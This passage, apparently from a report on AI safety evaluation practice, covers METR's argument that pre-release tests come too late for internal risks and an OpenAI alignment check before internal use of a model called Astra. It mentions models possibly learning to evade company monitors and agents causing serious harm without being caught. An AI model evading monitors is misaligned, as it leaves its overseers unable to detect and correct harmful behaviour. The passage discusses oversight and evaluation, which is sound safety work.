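METR had already argued that tests just before a launch come too late for risks inside a company, and it repeated this after testing GPT-5. Ten months later, METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test could not establish whether models were learning to evade a company's monitors. Establishing that would require deep access to the company's internal systems. METR now proposes to examine developers' internal incidents and to assess whether their agents could cause serious harm without being caught.

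For Astra, OpenAI moved one of its checks earlier by introducing an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, followed by a period of restricted use. This gives safety staff a chance to stop a model before it reaches their colleagues, in some cases months before any public launch. But researchers waiting for a better model can press for quick approval just as a product team can, so the check will need enough time and someone with the authority to insist on that time.
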